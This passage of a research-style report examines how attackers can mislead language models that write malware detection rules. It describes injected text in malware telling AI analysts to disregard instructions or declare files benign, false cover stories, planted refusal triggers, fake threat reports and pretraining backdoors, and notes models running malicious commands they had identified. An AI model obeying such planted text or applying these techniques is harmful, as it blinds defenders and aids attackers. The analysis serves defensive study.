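Saul and colleagues describe an earlier collection of sandbox logs in which the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the samples, and all of those were malware. A conventional classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of malware. Saul and colleagues expect a language model to ignore it, because the model can recognise Spotify as a music service. They did not test this, but offered it as a possible reason why their rules kept working as malware changed.

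Rules written from malware first seen by September 2019 caught an average of 94.2% of the malware in the following year. In a second experiment with malware from 2026, new rules caught 93.9% of 589 samples that Saul and colleagues had set aside for testing. If most of the rules had relied on incidental features of particular samples, the detection rates would probably have been much lower.

But Saul and colleagues counted a sample as caught if any rule matched it, and they had about two surviving rules for every malware sample in the original training set. Many rules could have relied on disposable features without much effect on the number of samples caught. This redundancy might also help against deliberate decoys, because the attacker would have to mislead the model on every rule that could catch the next version.

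Other results suggest that models do get distracted. Rehman and colleagues filtered out background traffic partly because it distracted the model. Their system also keeps a flow when the evidence about it is ambiguous, which avoids discarding real attacks but would help a decoy get through. RuleLLM generated 452 YARA rules, and 65 of them matched no malicious package, even though nobody had tried to mislead the model.

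General knowledge can help a language model dismiss the string "Spotify", but the model has to judge an invented mutex name by its appearance or by what the program does with it. Although decompiled code may show that nothing depends on the mutex, a model that sees only a list of strings cannot check this. Language models are therefore probably better than classical generators at ignoring accidental features that have a familiar, harmless explanation, but there is much less reason to expect them to ignore a feature that an attacker designed to look malicious.

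### Flooding shared sample collections

Trail of Bits warns that rules written from a single sample are brittle. One defence is to write rules from several samples, as RuleLLM does. A malware author can defeat this by putting the same decoys in every copy, as in the red-herring attacks on Polygraph. An attacker can also flood the collections that defenders take samples from.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case of this kind from 2020. Researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the case, many samples had appeared on a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent strings, code that was 74% to 98% similar, and the same compilation time. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many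 variants.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, identifies the platform as VirusTotal and reports that some of the variants would not run. An earlier version of the case, in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, reports that most of the files would not run, that several antivirus companies still classified them as the ransomware, and that the files poisoned the data machine-learning models used to recognise the family.

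The case shows that someone could flood a shared collection with broken files and get companies to label them as malware. The accounts do not show that any company's detection got worse as a result, nor do they establish who uploaded the files or why. None of them involves a language model writing rules.

A similar flood could still affect a rule writer. Suppose a collection holds 50 real variants of a malware family and someone adds 950 mutants of one of them. A string once found only in that variant now appears in 951 of the 1,000 files. A frequency-based generator would treat it as a nearly constant feature of the family. If a language model received three files at random, all three would be that variant or its mutants 86% of the time, and they would contain little evidence that the family can work without the string.

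Removing exact duplicates would not help, because each mutant is a different file. Grouping similar code, as RuleLLM does, might confine the mutants to one group, so that the real variants still get their own rules. This would work less well if the real variants were similar enough to the mutants to be grouped with them.

Attackers can also get harmless programs into shared malware collections. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues describe label spoofing, in which an attacker inserts small malicious patterns into benign apps so that antivirus scanners flag them and the collections record them as malware. Lan and colleagues designed the attack to corrupt the training data of malware classifiers, but a rule writer that drew on the same collections might base rules on an app's legitimate code. Those rules could block the original app, much as the doctored copies of printer software led Microsoft's scanner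 to quarantine the genuine software.

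## Can text inside a sample or report give the model instructions?

A decoy misleads a model about which features matter. An attacker can also write text addressed to the model, hoping it will abandon the analysis or change the result. Prompt injection is text in the material a model analyses that the model treats as an instruction. Malware authors have put such text in their files since at least January 2025. False statements often work on recent models, though plain commands rarely do.

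### Why a model can mistake evidence for an instruction

A rule-writing model receives a single stream of text containing the developer's instructions followed by evidence such as strings, code, logs or a threat report. Developers can put markers around the evidence and train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but that priority is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can imitate the markers. Fetterman (2026) explains in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that a model that does not strictly separate the analyst's question from the file may treat a sentence in the file as an authoritative instruction.

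In direct prompt injection, the user of an application types the hostile text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates this form to September 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave an early account of indirect prompt injection, where the text arrives in material the application retrieves, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They demonstrated it on test applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Models that write detection rules face the indirect form, because the user is the defender and the attacker supplies only the sample or report.

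A language model might follow an instruction in a sample to ignore a worm. Classical generators were not vulnerable to this because they treated samples only as data. Polygraph would have treated the instruction as one more token, which an attacker could have used at most as a red herring.

An instruction can reach the model through the readable strings in compiled malware or a comment in a script or package. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that attackers also control many log fields, including web addresses, domain lookups and the usernames in failed logins.

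### Malware that addresses AI analysts

In June 2025 an anonymous user uploaded a half-finished piece of malware called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the malware instructing any model that read the code to disregard its existing instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tried the sample on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Neither followed the planted instructions, and both continued the analysis.

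FRUITSHELL, a simpler example, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. It has a comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, saying that they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four attackers.

Koi, a security company, reported a similar case in November 2025. A package in npm, the main public repository for JavaScript code, posed as an add-on for a popular code checker and stole passwords and access keys. It also contained an unused line of text with a request to the reader to forget what it knew and accept the code as legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads. That figure is not evidence that the line worked, because npm had left the package up after another group identified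 an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. Koi did not know whether the text had fooled any tool, and its own scanner flagged the package because of the text.

Some malware found in 2026 is designed to stop the analysis rather than change the verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Mac computers, which the company links to North Korea, containing 38 fake system messages. The messages report expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures, and they imitate the markers that analysis software places around a sample. A model that treated them as real might stop the analysis because its session appeared to have failed. SentinelLABS did not report testing whether this works.

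ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that a model would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the model's available context before the real code began.

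Refusals are a problem for defenders even when no attacker causes them. Cisco Talos warned in a newsletter that refusals can slow or halt automated investigations. When the company tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings, higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses.

Fetterman traced these techniques through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. He argues that defenders can always detect the text because it has to be readable. This argument is convincing for a message that openly addresses an AI system, but less so for a false product description, which looks like text in ordinary software.

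A model might also put a sentence addressed to AI systems in the detection rule, because such sentences are rare and obviously suspicious. The sentence would then act as a decoy. A rule based on FRUITSHELL's comment would have caught the nine copied scripts but missed any version of FRUITSHELL without the comment.

### What an injection could do to a rule

None of these cases involved a system known to write detection rules, so the likely effects on such a system have to be inferred from how it works.

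The simplest outcome of a planted instruction is that the model labels the sample harmless and writes no rule. This would be harder against RuleLLM, which starts from packages already known to be malicious. RuleAutoPilot is more exposed, because its model can classify a recording as containing nothing distinctive enough to match. A refusal would also leave the defender without a rule. An operator might not notice another missing rule, since RuleAutoPilot already discards some of its drafts.

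An attacker could instead use an injection to weaken the rule. They might write in the sample that their server's address belongs to the sandbox, leading the model to leave the address out of the rule and rely on a decoy. The rule could then pass all of RuleAutoPilot's checks but miss the next version of the malware.

The text could describe a legitimate domain as part of the attack so that the defender blocks it. Chung and Mok needed many connections to achieve this against Autograph. A single false statement might be enough against a language model, but only if the model treated the domain as sufficient evidence by itself. If the rule also required features of the malware, ordinary visits to the domain would not trigger it.

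The damage could go beyond the rule if the model can use tools. Check Point noted that some malware-analysis set-ups let a model run commands on the analyst's computer. An attacker could use an injection there to try to delete evidence or install malware. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models with access to a command line could be induced to install malware, and 17 of 18 were vulnerable. Five of them ran the command even though they had identified it as malicious in their reasoning. But the hostile text in that test came in the user's own message. A model should give less weight to text in a sample, so the result is better evidence of what a compromised model could do than of how often a sample could compromise one.

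### How often injections succeed

Tests of security assistants in 2026 suggest that direct commands now have little effect. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares how two models, Gemini 4 and the smaller flash-lite, handled the same security alerts with and without injected text. The text included commands to classify the activity as benign or ignore the model's instructions. In the harsher test, it appeared in every field of the attack's events that an attacker could write to.

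The text never caused Gemini 4 to close a case. Instead, the model raised its verdict to malicious in cases containing the text. Flash-lite closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Verdicts changed about 10% of the time anyway, so the one closed case is little evidence that the text worked. The paper calls fixed instructions of this kind a weak test.

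Pandey and Bhujang also found that direct commands never made a model suppress an alert it was asked to classify. Summaries were much more vulnerable. Text that manipulated the context of the logs succeeded 96% of the time without defences, and 38% of the time when the assistant had to use a constrained output format. Across all their tests, the strongest defence reduced the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. The weakness in summaries matters for systems like RuleLLM, which rely on the model's own written analysis.

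The effect of an 11.8% success rate on a defender would depend on the attacker's goal. Suppose the defender writes separate rules from three samples, and each injection succeeds independently. The attacker would get malware past all three rules only 0.16% of the time, because all three injections must succeed, but would get a harmless program blocked 31% of the time, because one success is enough. In practice, the same text would tend to succeed or fail on all three samples, which would bring the two figures closer together.

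Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison between commands and false statements. Their attack, ALIBI, shares its name with an unrelated attack on code reviewers that uses false comments. They gave Windows malware an extra section that never runs and that falsely identifies the file as part of a real security product. The section also describes functions such as monitoring files and sending data as normal for that product. The researchers also altered details such as the version number and build date to match.

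The group started with 35 malware samples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly labeled malicious. Adding explicit commands changed none of the verdicts to benign, but adding the cover story changed 30. Choi and colleagues classify the cover story as prompt injection because it reaches the model by the same route as the commands, although it contains none.

The story worked best when it explained the malware's behaviour. In an earlier version of the test, without the altered details, claiming that the file was an academic sample produced a benign verdict 40% of the time. The figure was 51% for a claim that the file was part of an authorised security test and 83% for the security-product story. The same approach was less effective on Linux malware that looked more like software for hijacking household devices than like a security product. Gemini called 16 of the 40 samples benign.

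The cover story had less effect on the other two models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither rated any of the 35 Windows samples benign, but GPT rated 25 of them below malicious, and Claude rated 15 that way. These figures may overstate the cover story's effect. Choi and colleagues chose the samples by Gemini's original verdicts, so GPT and Claude might have rated some of them only suspicious even without the cover story.

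*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests a task closer to writing a rule from a report. Models had to turn industrial documents into structured records for purposes such as procurement and customs classification. Injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. Commands to override the task succeeded 36% to 58% of the time, depending on the task, and text designed to falsify the record succeeded 74% to 97% of the time.

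A detection rule is also a structured record, so the result suggests that a strict output format offers limited protection. A wrong domain fits the format as well as the right one. False statements may succeed more often because they do not conflict with the developer's instructions. The model can follow those instructions exactly and still produce a bad rule if it accepts a false statement as true.

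### Defences against attackers who keep trying

The attackers in the tests of Gemini 4 and the cover story used fixed text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who revise their text. The automated attacks proposed a piece of text, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

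Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful material. The table shows some of the results for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
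|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to block injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to block injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and compares its tool use | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

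Some of these defences had looked very effective against the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Many of the successful texts contained no obvious command to ignore the user. One presented the attacker's request as a step the model had to complete before doing the user's task. Another looked like a note about company policy on rescheduling meetings. For a malware analyst, the equivalent might be a note about which addresses belong to the test network. A detector strict enough to block such text would also block many harmless documents.

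On a selected subset of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human participants collectively succeeded every time, which means that at least one person got through each defence, not that every attempt worked. The automated figures apply to attackers with plenty of computing power and many chances to query the system. When attacking detectors, they could also see the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

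A malware author would not always have those advantages. Unlike an open-weight model, a security company's private rule-writing model gives an attacker little feedback. The attacker might learn only that a later version of the malware got through, not whether the injection was the reason. Text tuned on one model may also fail on another. Nasr and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how many malware samples would mislead a particular rule-writing model, but they are good evidence that a defence can block most fixed attacks and still be unsafe.

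The better results for newer models do not overturn that conclusion. Gemini 4 resisted fixed commands, but Nasr and colleagues' attackers would have abandoned those commands after a few failures. The defences tested in 2026 stopped only some attacks, even when the attacker did not adapt. Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the attacker controlled the strings and metadata in a file and that it should verify any claims in them. It then classified 15 of 35 malware samples as benign, down from 29.

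SentinelLABS advises developers to treat everything in a sample as hostile and to be prepared to withhold some of it from the model. Developers can also limit the harm by separating the model that reads a sample from the tools that act on its output. But a model cannot write a detection rule without the strings, commands and addresses in the evidence, so it has to read text that an attacker wrote.

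## Can false threat reports produce wrong rules?

A threat report can mislead a language model that writes detection rules even if the report contains no instructions to the model. Reports list domains, files and commands for defenders to look for, so a false statement about one of these can be copied directly into a rule. An attacker can publish a false report, or plant evidence that leads an honest analyst to write one.

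Researchers have tested parts of this attack. People and models accept many false reports, and security companies pass on harmless domains that defenders then block. None of the experiments had a model write a rule from a false report, so the claim that the rule would be wrong is an inference from how rule writers work.

### From a false report to a rule

Suppose that someone who is spreading a password stealer by email publishes this on a new security blog:

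> The stealer arrives as an invoice. It runs as `ledgersync.exe` and uses PowerShell to copy Chrome's saved passwords. It sends them to `gate.example.net` and downloads new modules from `updates.example.com`.

Most of this report is true, but the stealer runs as `docview.exe`. `ledgersync.exe` is the updater for a legitimate accounting program and gets updates from `updates.example.com`. The attacker loses little by revealing `gate.example.net` if they are about to move to another server. Including it also makes the report more believable, because a defender who looks up the address may find that other companies have already flagged it.

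A rule writer first extracts indicators and behaviour, which here would be two domains, a process name and the copying of passwords. The wording does not distinguish the true details from the false ones, so the rule writer lists the legitimate domain alongside the attacker's. The rule cannot include the real process name because the report omits it.

Models can make the same mistake with an honest report. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) points out that real reports mention other groups that used the same methods, and other attacks by the same group. Models easily confuse these with details of the attack itself. For example, an analyst might correctly write that the stealer came bundled with the accounting program, which kept contacting its usual update server, and a model might still list that server as malicious.

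The next step is to map the details to log fields. In Sigma, `Image` is the program that ran, `ParentImage` is the program that started it, and `QueryName` is the domain that a computer looked up. A faithful mapping puts `ledgersync.exe` in `ParentImage` and both domains in `QueryName`. But in the logs of a real theft, `ParentImage` would contain `docview.exe`.

The model may add errors of its own. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), which presents a model trained to write Sigma rules, notes that general-purpose models often choose the wrong log source or a field that the logs do not support. A rule that required `Image` to be both PowerShell and `ledgersync.exe` would never fire, because each event has only one value in that field.

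Finally, the model drafts the rule. A reasonable version would be:

```
detection:
  parent:
    ParentImage|endswith: '\ledgersync.exe'
  theft:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: '\Default\Login Data'
  condition: parent and theft
```

This rule misses the stealer. Other conditions would have different effects:

| Condition | Real password theft | Accounting program's updater |
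|---|---|---|
| `parent and theft` | Missed | Ignored |
| `parent or theft` | Caught | Flagged whenever it starts another program |
| `parent` | Missed | Flagged whenever it starts another program |
| `theft` | Caught | Ignored |

Only the last condition avoids both errors. A model might use it because malware authors can rename a program whenever they like. But backup scripts may also copy Chrome's password file, so a model could keep the process name to make the rule more specific and avoid false positives.

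The domains would probably go into a separate rule that matches either one. If the defender automatically blocks whatever the rule matches, the accounting program would stop receiving updates, including security fixes. Requiring both domains would not work in a simple Sigma rule, because each logged lookup contains only one domain. To require both, the defender would need a rule that links several events.

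Checking the rule against the report would not expose either error. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) evaluates a system that writes Sigma rules from reports. Its measures include whether a rule converts into a working log query, is consistent with the report, and covers the techniques the report describes. The rule that misses the stealer would do well on all three. FALCON's automatic comparison of rules with reports has the same weakness.

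### Experiments with fake reports

The idea of mass-producing fake threat reports is older than the current language models that write detection rules. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports about hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and had it write the rest.

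Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes. They accepted the fakes in 220 of 280 judgments (79%) and the genuine texts in 206 of 280 (74%). The paper reports an overall accuracy of 36.8%, but its counts give 47.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The participants could not use search engines or other outside sources, so the result shows how plausible the fakes were, not whether checking would have exposed them. The errors in the fakes were also not aimed at any particular effect. For example, one fake described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian, which would not change most detection rules.

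Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake sentence about the SolarWinds hack to a program that turns reports into a searchable database of facts. In that hack, attackers compromised a maker of network-monitoring software. As a result of the fake sentence, the program recorded "clicks an icon" as one of the attackers' methods, and a search for campaigns that used this method returned the SolarWinds hack. The group warned that an attacker could also insert chosen network addresses or process names into the fakes, as in the password-stealer example, but left that for later work.

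Generating such text has since become easier. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, generated it with TinyLlama, a model small enough to train further on a personal computer with one graphics card. Security professionals again identified the fakes only about half the time. A purpose-built detector was right 98.5% of the time on its test set and 88.5% on unseen data. But the detector distinguishes generated reports from authentic ones and doesn't check whether their statements are true. An attacker could write the password-stealer report by hand in a few minutes, and an honest company might use a model to write up accurate findings.

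In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) tested the filters that decide which online posts enter a threat-intelligence system. They started with 11,074 genuine security tweets. For each tweet, a program picked out the three words that most marked it as a security message. GPT-4o kept those words and rewrote the rest so that the tweet was no longer about security. One rewritten tweet announces a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module" and includes what looks like a vulnerability number. In security, RCE normally stands for remote code execution, a serious kind of flaw.

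Shafee and colleagues refined their prompt over five rounds to make the fake texts more convincing. Three professionals then removed the texts that did not resemble security messages, leaving 9,734. The group tested these on three filters, a specialised classifier and two general models, and repeated the experiment with passages from threat reports. The table shows how often each filter wrongly accepted a text as security-related.

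| Filter | Tweets, first prompt | Tweets, refined prompt | Report passages, refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% |

GPT-4o accepted most of the fakes even though it had written that kind of text itself. But these figures do not measure how often a false threat report would succeed, because the filters judged only whether a text was about security. A false report about a password stealer is about security, so even a perfect filter of this kind would accept it. The experiment is better evidence that an attacker could overwhelm analysts with irrelevant messages.

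*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the kind of false report that could change a rule. In its hypothetical example, an attacker sets up a domain for a future campaign and publishes a blog post about it in advance. The post, by an invented security company, describes the domain as a harmless update server for a browser extension. It mentions that none of 98 scanners on VirusTotal had flagged the domain and advises readers to suppress alerts.

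When Jia and colleagues asked a language model about the domain, it relied on the post and answered that the domain was benign. One post was enough because no other document in the collection discussed the domain. The claim about VirusTotal would probably be true of any domain that nobody had yet used in an attack, so a defender who checked it would find nothing wrong.

If a rule writer believed the post, it might leave the domain out of a rule or add an exception for it, and the rule could then miss the attack. Jia and colleagues did not test whether this happens. They tried the scenario with one domain and a collection of about 300 excerpts, and they describe their threat-report tests as illustrative. When they gave the model a credibility score for each source, it answered that it did not know.

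### Planted evidence in honest reports

An attacker can plant evidence in malware that leads analysts to write the false report themselves. The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that attacked computers connected with the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. According to Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags*, suspicion fell variously on Russia, China and North Korea.

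Kaspersky's analysts explained on Securelist how the attackers had encouraged some of this confusion. The malware included a wiper, a program that destroys files, and its deletion code resembled code from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The wiper also had exactly the same Rich header as a Lazarus program. Microsoft's build tools leave this record in most Windows programs, listing the tools that produced the file and how many items each one contributed. A matching header would normally suggest that the same people had built both programs on the same system.

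But the wiper's code did not match its header. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft development tool from the 1990s. The code referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its startup routine came from Visual Studio 2010. When the analysts built an equivalent program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

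They also found another version of the wiper, apparently compiled soon after the attack on the hotels in Pyeongchang. It had a genuine header, presumably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to replace it. In October 2020 the British government attributed cyberattacks on the Olympics to Russia. The announcement is listed in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

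Some analysts at other companies had pointed out the similarities to Lazarus and to Chinese groups. The similarities were real, so analysts could report them honestly and still mislead readers about who was responsible. Cisco Talos noted that groups may share code for ordinary reasons or include another group's features to mislead analysts.

The published accounts concern attribution, not detection rules, but a model could base a rule on the same error. If a report said the Rich header identified the attackers, a rule based on that header would catch the first wiper but miss the version with the genuine header. The copied header would have misled the rule writer, whether or not the attackers intended that. A report that named Lazarus might also lead a rule writer to look up that group's servers and tools and write rules for the wrong attacker. A rule based on what the wiper did, such as deleting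 backup copies, would not depend on who built it.

### Harmless domains in threat feeds

Defenders also receive indicators through threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of domains, addresses and file hashes. A feed usually contains far less explanation than a report, so a rule writer has less information for spotting a wrong entry.

Language models can make errors even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 people who produce threat intelligence at five organisations. Thirteen named separating malicious indicators from background noise as a recurring difficulty. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attack campaigns. The models separated malicious indicators from harmless activity better than fixed rules did. But they recovered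 only a fraction of the indicators that human analysts had labelled, and they had trouble tying every claim to the evidence.

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, showed that someone could also deliberately put harmless domains into circulation. They sent harmless programs to 30 security companies and services. Each program imitated malware that records keystrokes, so scanners would judge it malicious. Each time a program ran, it contacted a unique web address under a domain the researchers controlled. The address identified the company that had received the program and the particular run, so the researchers could follow the program and its indicators from one company to the next.

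Two-thirds of the companies ran the programs they received, but only 17% shared the indicators they found. When the indicators spread, defenders almost always blocked them or had them taken down. Two of the 30 companies helped take down domains.

The companies had good reason to suspect a program that seemed to log keystrokes, but they may have been wrong to treat the domain it contacted as malicious too. The researchers owned the domains, and nobody else used them. The experiment therefore does not show that the same method would have blocked a popular update server, because a company might have recognised the server and left it off the list.

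Galloway and colleagues also found more than 800 files, uploaded to VirusTotal over 90 days in early 2025, that contained addresses associated with particular sandboxes. They interpret these uploads as attempts to evade analysis, not to get a harmless domain blocked.

Both studies used specially prepared samples, so neither provides an error rate for the feeds that defenders use every day. Even a low error rate would be a poor measure of the danger from attackers, because accidental errors may fall on domains that hardly anyone visits, while an attacker can choose one whose loss would do the most damage.

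### Several reports from one source

A defender might trust an indicator only if several reports mention it. That helps if the reports are based on independent analyses, but not if they are copied from one another.

The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a domain has a 20% chance of being malicious before anyone reports on it, so the odds are 1 to 4. An analyst who investigates it lists it 80% of the time if it is malicious and 10% of the time if it is harmless. A listing is therefore eight times as likely for a malicious domain, and each independent listing multiplies the odds by eight. After *n* independent listings,

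$$\text{odds of malicious} = \frac{1}{4} \times 8^n .$$

Three independent reports raise the odds that the domain is malicious to 128 to 1, or a probability of 99.2%. If the second and third authors copied the first, they would have listed the domain whether or not it was malicious. Their reports then add no evidence, so the odds stay at 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

Partial copying also weakens the evidence a great deal. Suppose the second and third authors each copy the listing half the time and investigate independently the other half. Each lists a malicious domain 90% of the time and a harmless one 55% of the time. Each of their listings then multiplies the odds that the domain is malicious by 1.6 instead of 8, and the probability that it is malicious after all three reports is 84%. If an attacker wrote the first report and would have listed the domain whether or not it was malicious,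 even that report provides no evidence.

The sources that rule writers rely on often copy from one another. Galloway and colleagues identified four central companies that add information to indicators from elsewhere and redistribute them. A domain that appears in several feeds may therefore have come from a single sandbox run. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 8.4 million occurrences of YARA rules in 1,853 public repositories and found that the vast majority were duplicates. In an earlier example, 14 scanners wrongly called the Panda Security file Bredolab, and their shared mistake looked like independent agreement.

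Removing exact duplicates would not solve the problem, because writers usually reword what they copy and an attacker can have a model do the same. Shafee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write ten paraphrases of each of their genuine tweets, and the specialised classifier accepted 88% of the 110,740 paraphrases as security-related.

Analysts who work separately can make the same mistake if the false evidence is in the malware itself. Two companies could each have examined their own copy of Olympic Destroyer, found the planted Lazarus header and published the same conclusion without reading each other's reports. A second report gives stronger support if it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as traffic recorded on a victim's network.

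### Would a model notice a contradiction?

A model that has both a report and a sample could compare them. In the password-stealer example, a sandbox recording would show `docview.exe` starting PowerShell, while the report names `ledgersync.exe`. FALCON and SIGMERGE work from reports alone, so they cannot make this comparison. Galloway and colleagues found that companies share domains far more often than they share the programs that contacted them, so many defenders would receive the false claim without the file that could disprove it.

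A model that has the sample may still fail to catch a false report. Vasan and colleagues' models had trouble tying claims to evidence, which suggests that models do not reliably check reports against samples, though the researchers were not testing deliberate contradictions. If a false report agreed with evidence planted in the sample, a model might also mistake the agreement for confirmation, as models may have done with repeated output from analysis tools in Santos-Grueiro's experiments. A direct test would give a model the same sample twice, once with an accurate report and once with an altered one, and compare the resulting rules.

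Even a careful model would find some contradictions hard to interpret. The stealer might use different process names on different computers, so the report and the recording could both be right. The safest response would be to leave the name out of the rule, or at least not to require it. A recording with no visit to `updates.example.com` would not prove that the stealer never contacts that domain, because malware may wait before contacting a server or behave differently in a sandbox.

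The attacker can also remove the contradiction by having the stealer contact the accounting program's update server. The recording would then match the report's claim that the malware visits the domain, but it would not show that the domain belongs to the attacker or that the malware downloads anything useful from it. To check, the model would have to examine what the server sent back and what the malware did with it.

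A model could also check a report's claims by querying the defender's logs, as models did with staged logs in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests. It might find that hundreds of office computers contact `updates.example.com` every day and that nearly all of them run the accounting program, which would be a good reason to keep the domain out of a blocking rule. Logs would be less useful against a false claim that a new domain is harmless, like the one in Jia and colleagues' blog post, because the defender's computers may never have contacted it.

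## Can attackers poison the model's training data or reference library?

A false threat report affects only the rules a model writes from it, but text planted in the model's training data or reference library could affect many later rules, including rules for malware that did not exist when the attacker planted the text. Researchers have poisoned language models by both routes, but their experiments did not involve models that write detection rules.

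A model first learns language and general knowledge from a huge collection of text, mostly web pages (pretraining). It then learns a particular task or way of behaving from a much smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). Many rule writers also look up documents and existing rules each time they draft a new rule, which doesn't change the model. The table compares poisoning each of these three sources with poisoning the pools of a classical generator.

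| What the attacker poisons | Access needed | Delay | How long it lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical generator's pools | Send traffic past the defender's monitor | Minutes for the suspicious pool, longer for the benign corpus | While the generator keeps the samples | Delete the samples and run the generator again |
| Pretraining text | Publish text that a developer's web crawler collects | Often months, until the developer trains a new model | The life of the model, though later training may weaken it | Retrain or replace the model |
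| Fine-tuning examples | Get examples into the training set or a source it draws on | Until the next round of fine-tuning | Until the developer fine-tunes the model again | Delete the examples and repeat the fine-tuning |
| Retrieved documents and rules | Get an entry into the library | Until the library next updates | Until someone deletes the entry | Delete the entry and any rules based on it |

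### Text used in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long stretch of gibberish.

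With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Attacks on Polygraph's Bayes signatures, by contrast, depended on the share of the pool that contained the planted tokens.

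This result does not show that 250 documents could corrupt detection rules. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to learn, whereas a corrupted rule would have to load correctly, detect the current sample and fail later in a way that helps the attacker. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. If it does, a malware author could include the trigger in a sample to stop a model from writing any rule, though the defender would probably notice the gibberish.

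Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained each one further on clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that the trigger called for a certain command, which downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server.

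When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned and the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string inside something like a log extract. This second test is closer to a malware sample, where the attacker can plant any string. With only 2,500 poisoned documents instead of about 500,000, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many are needed for more complicated behaviour.

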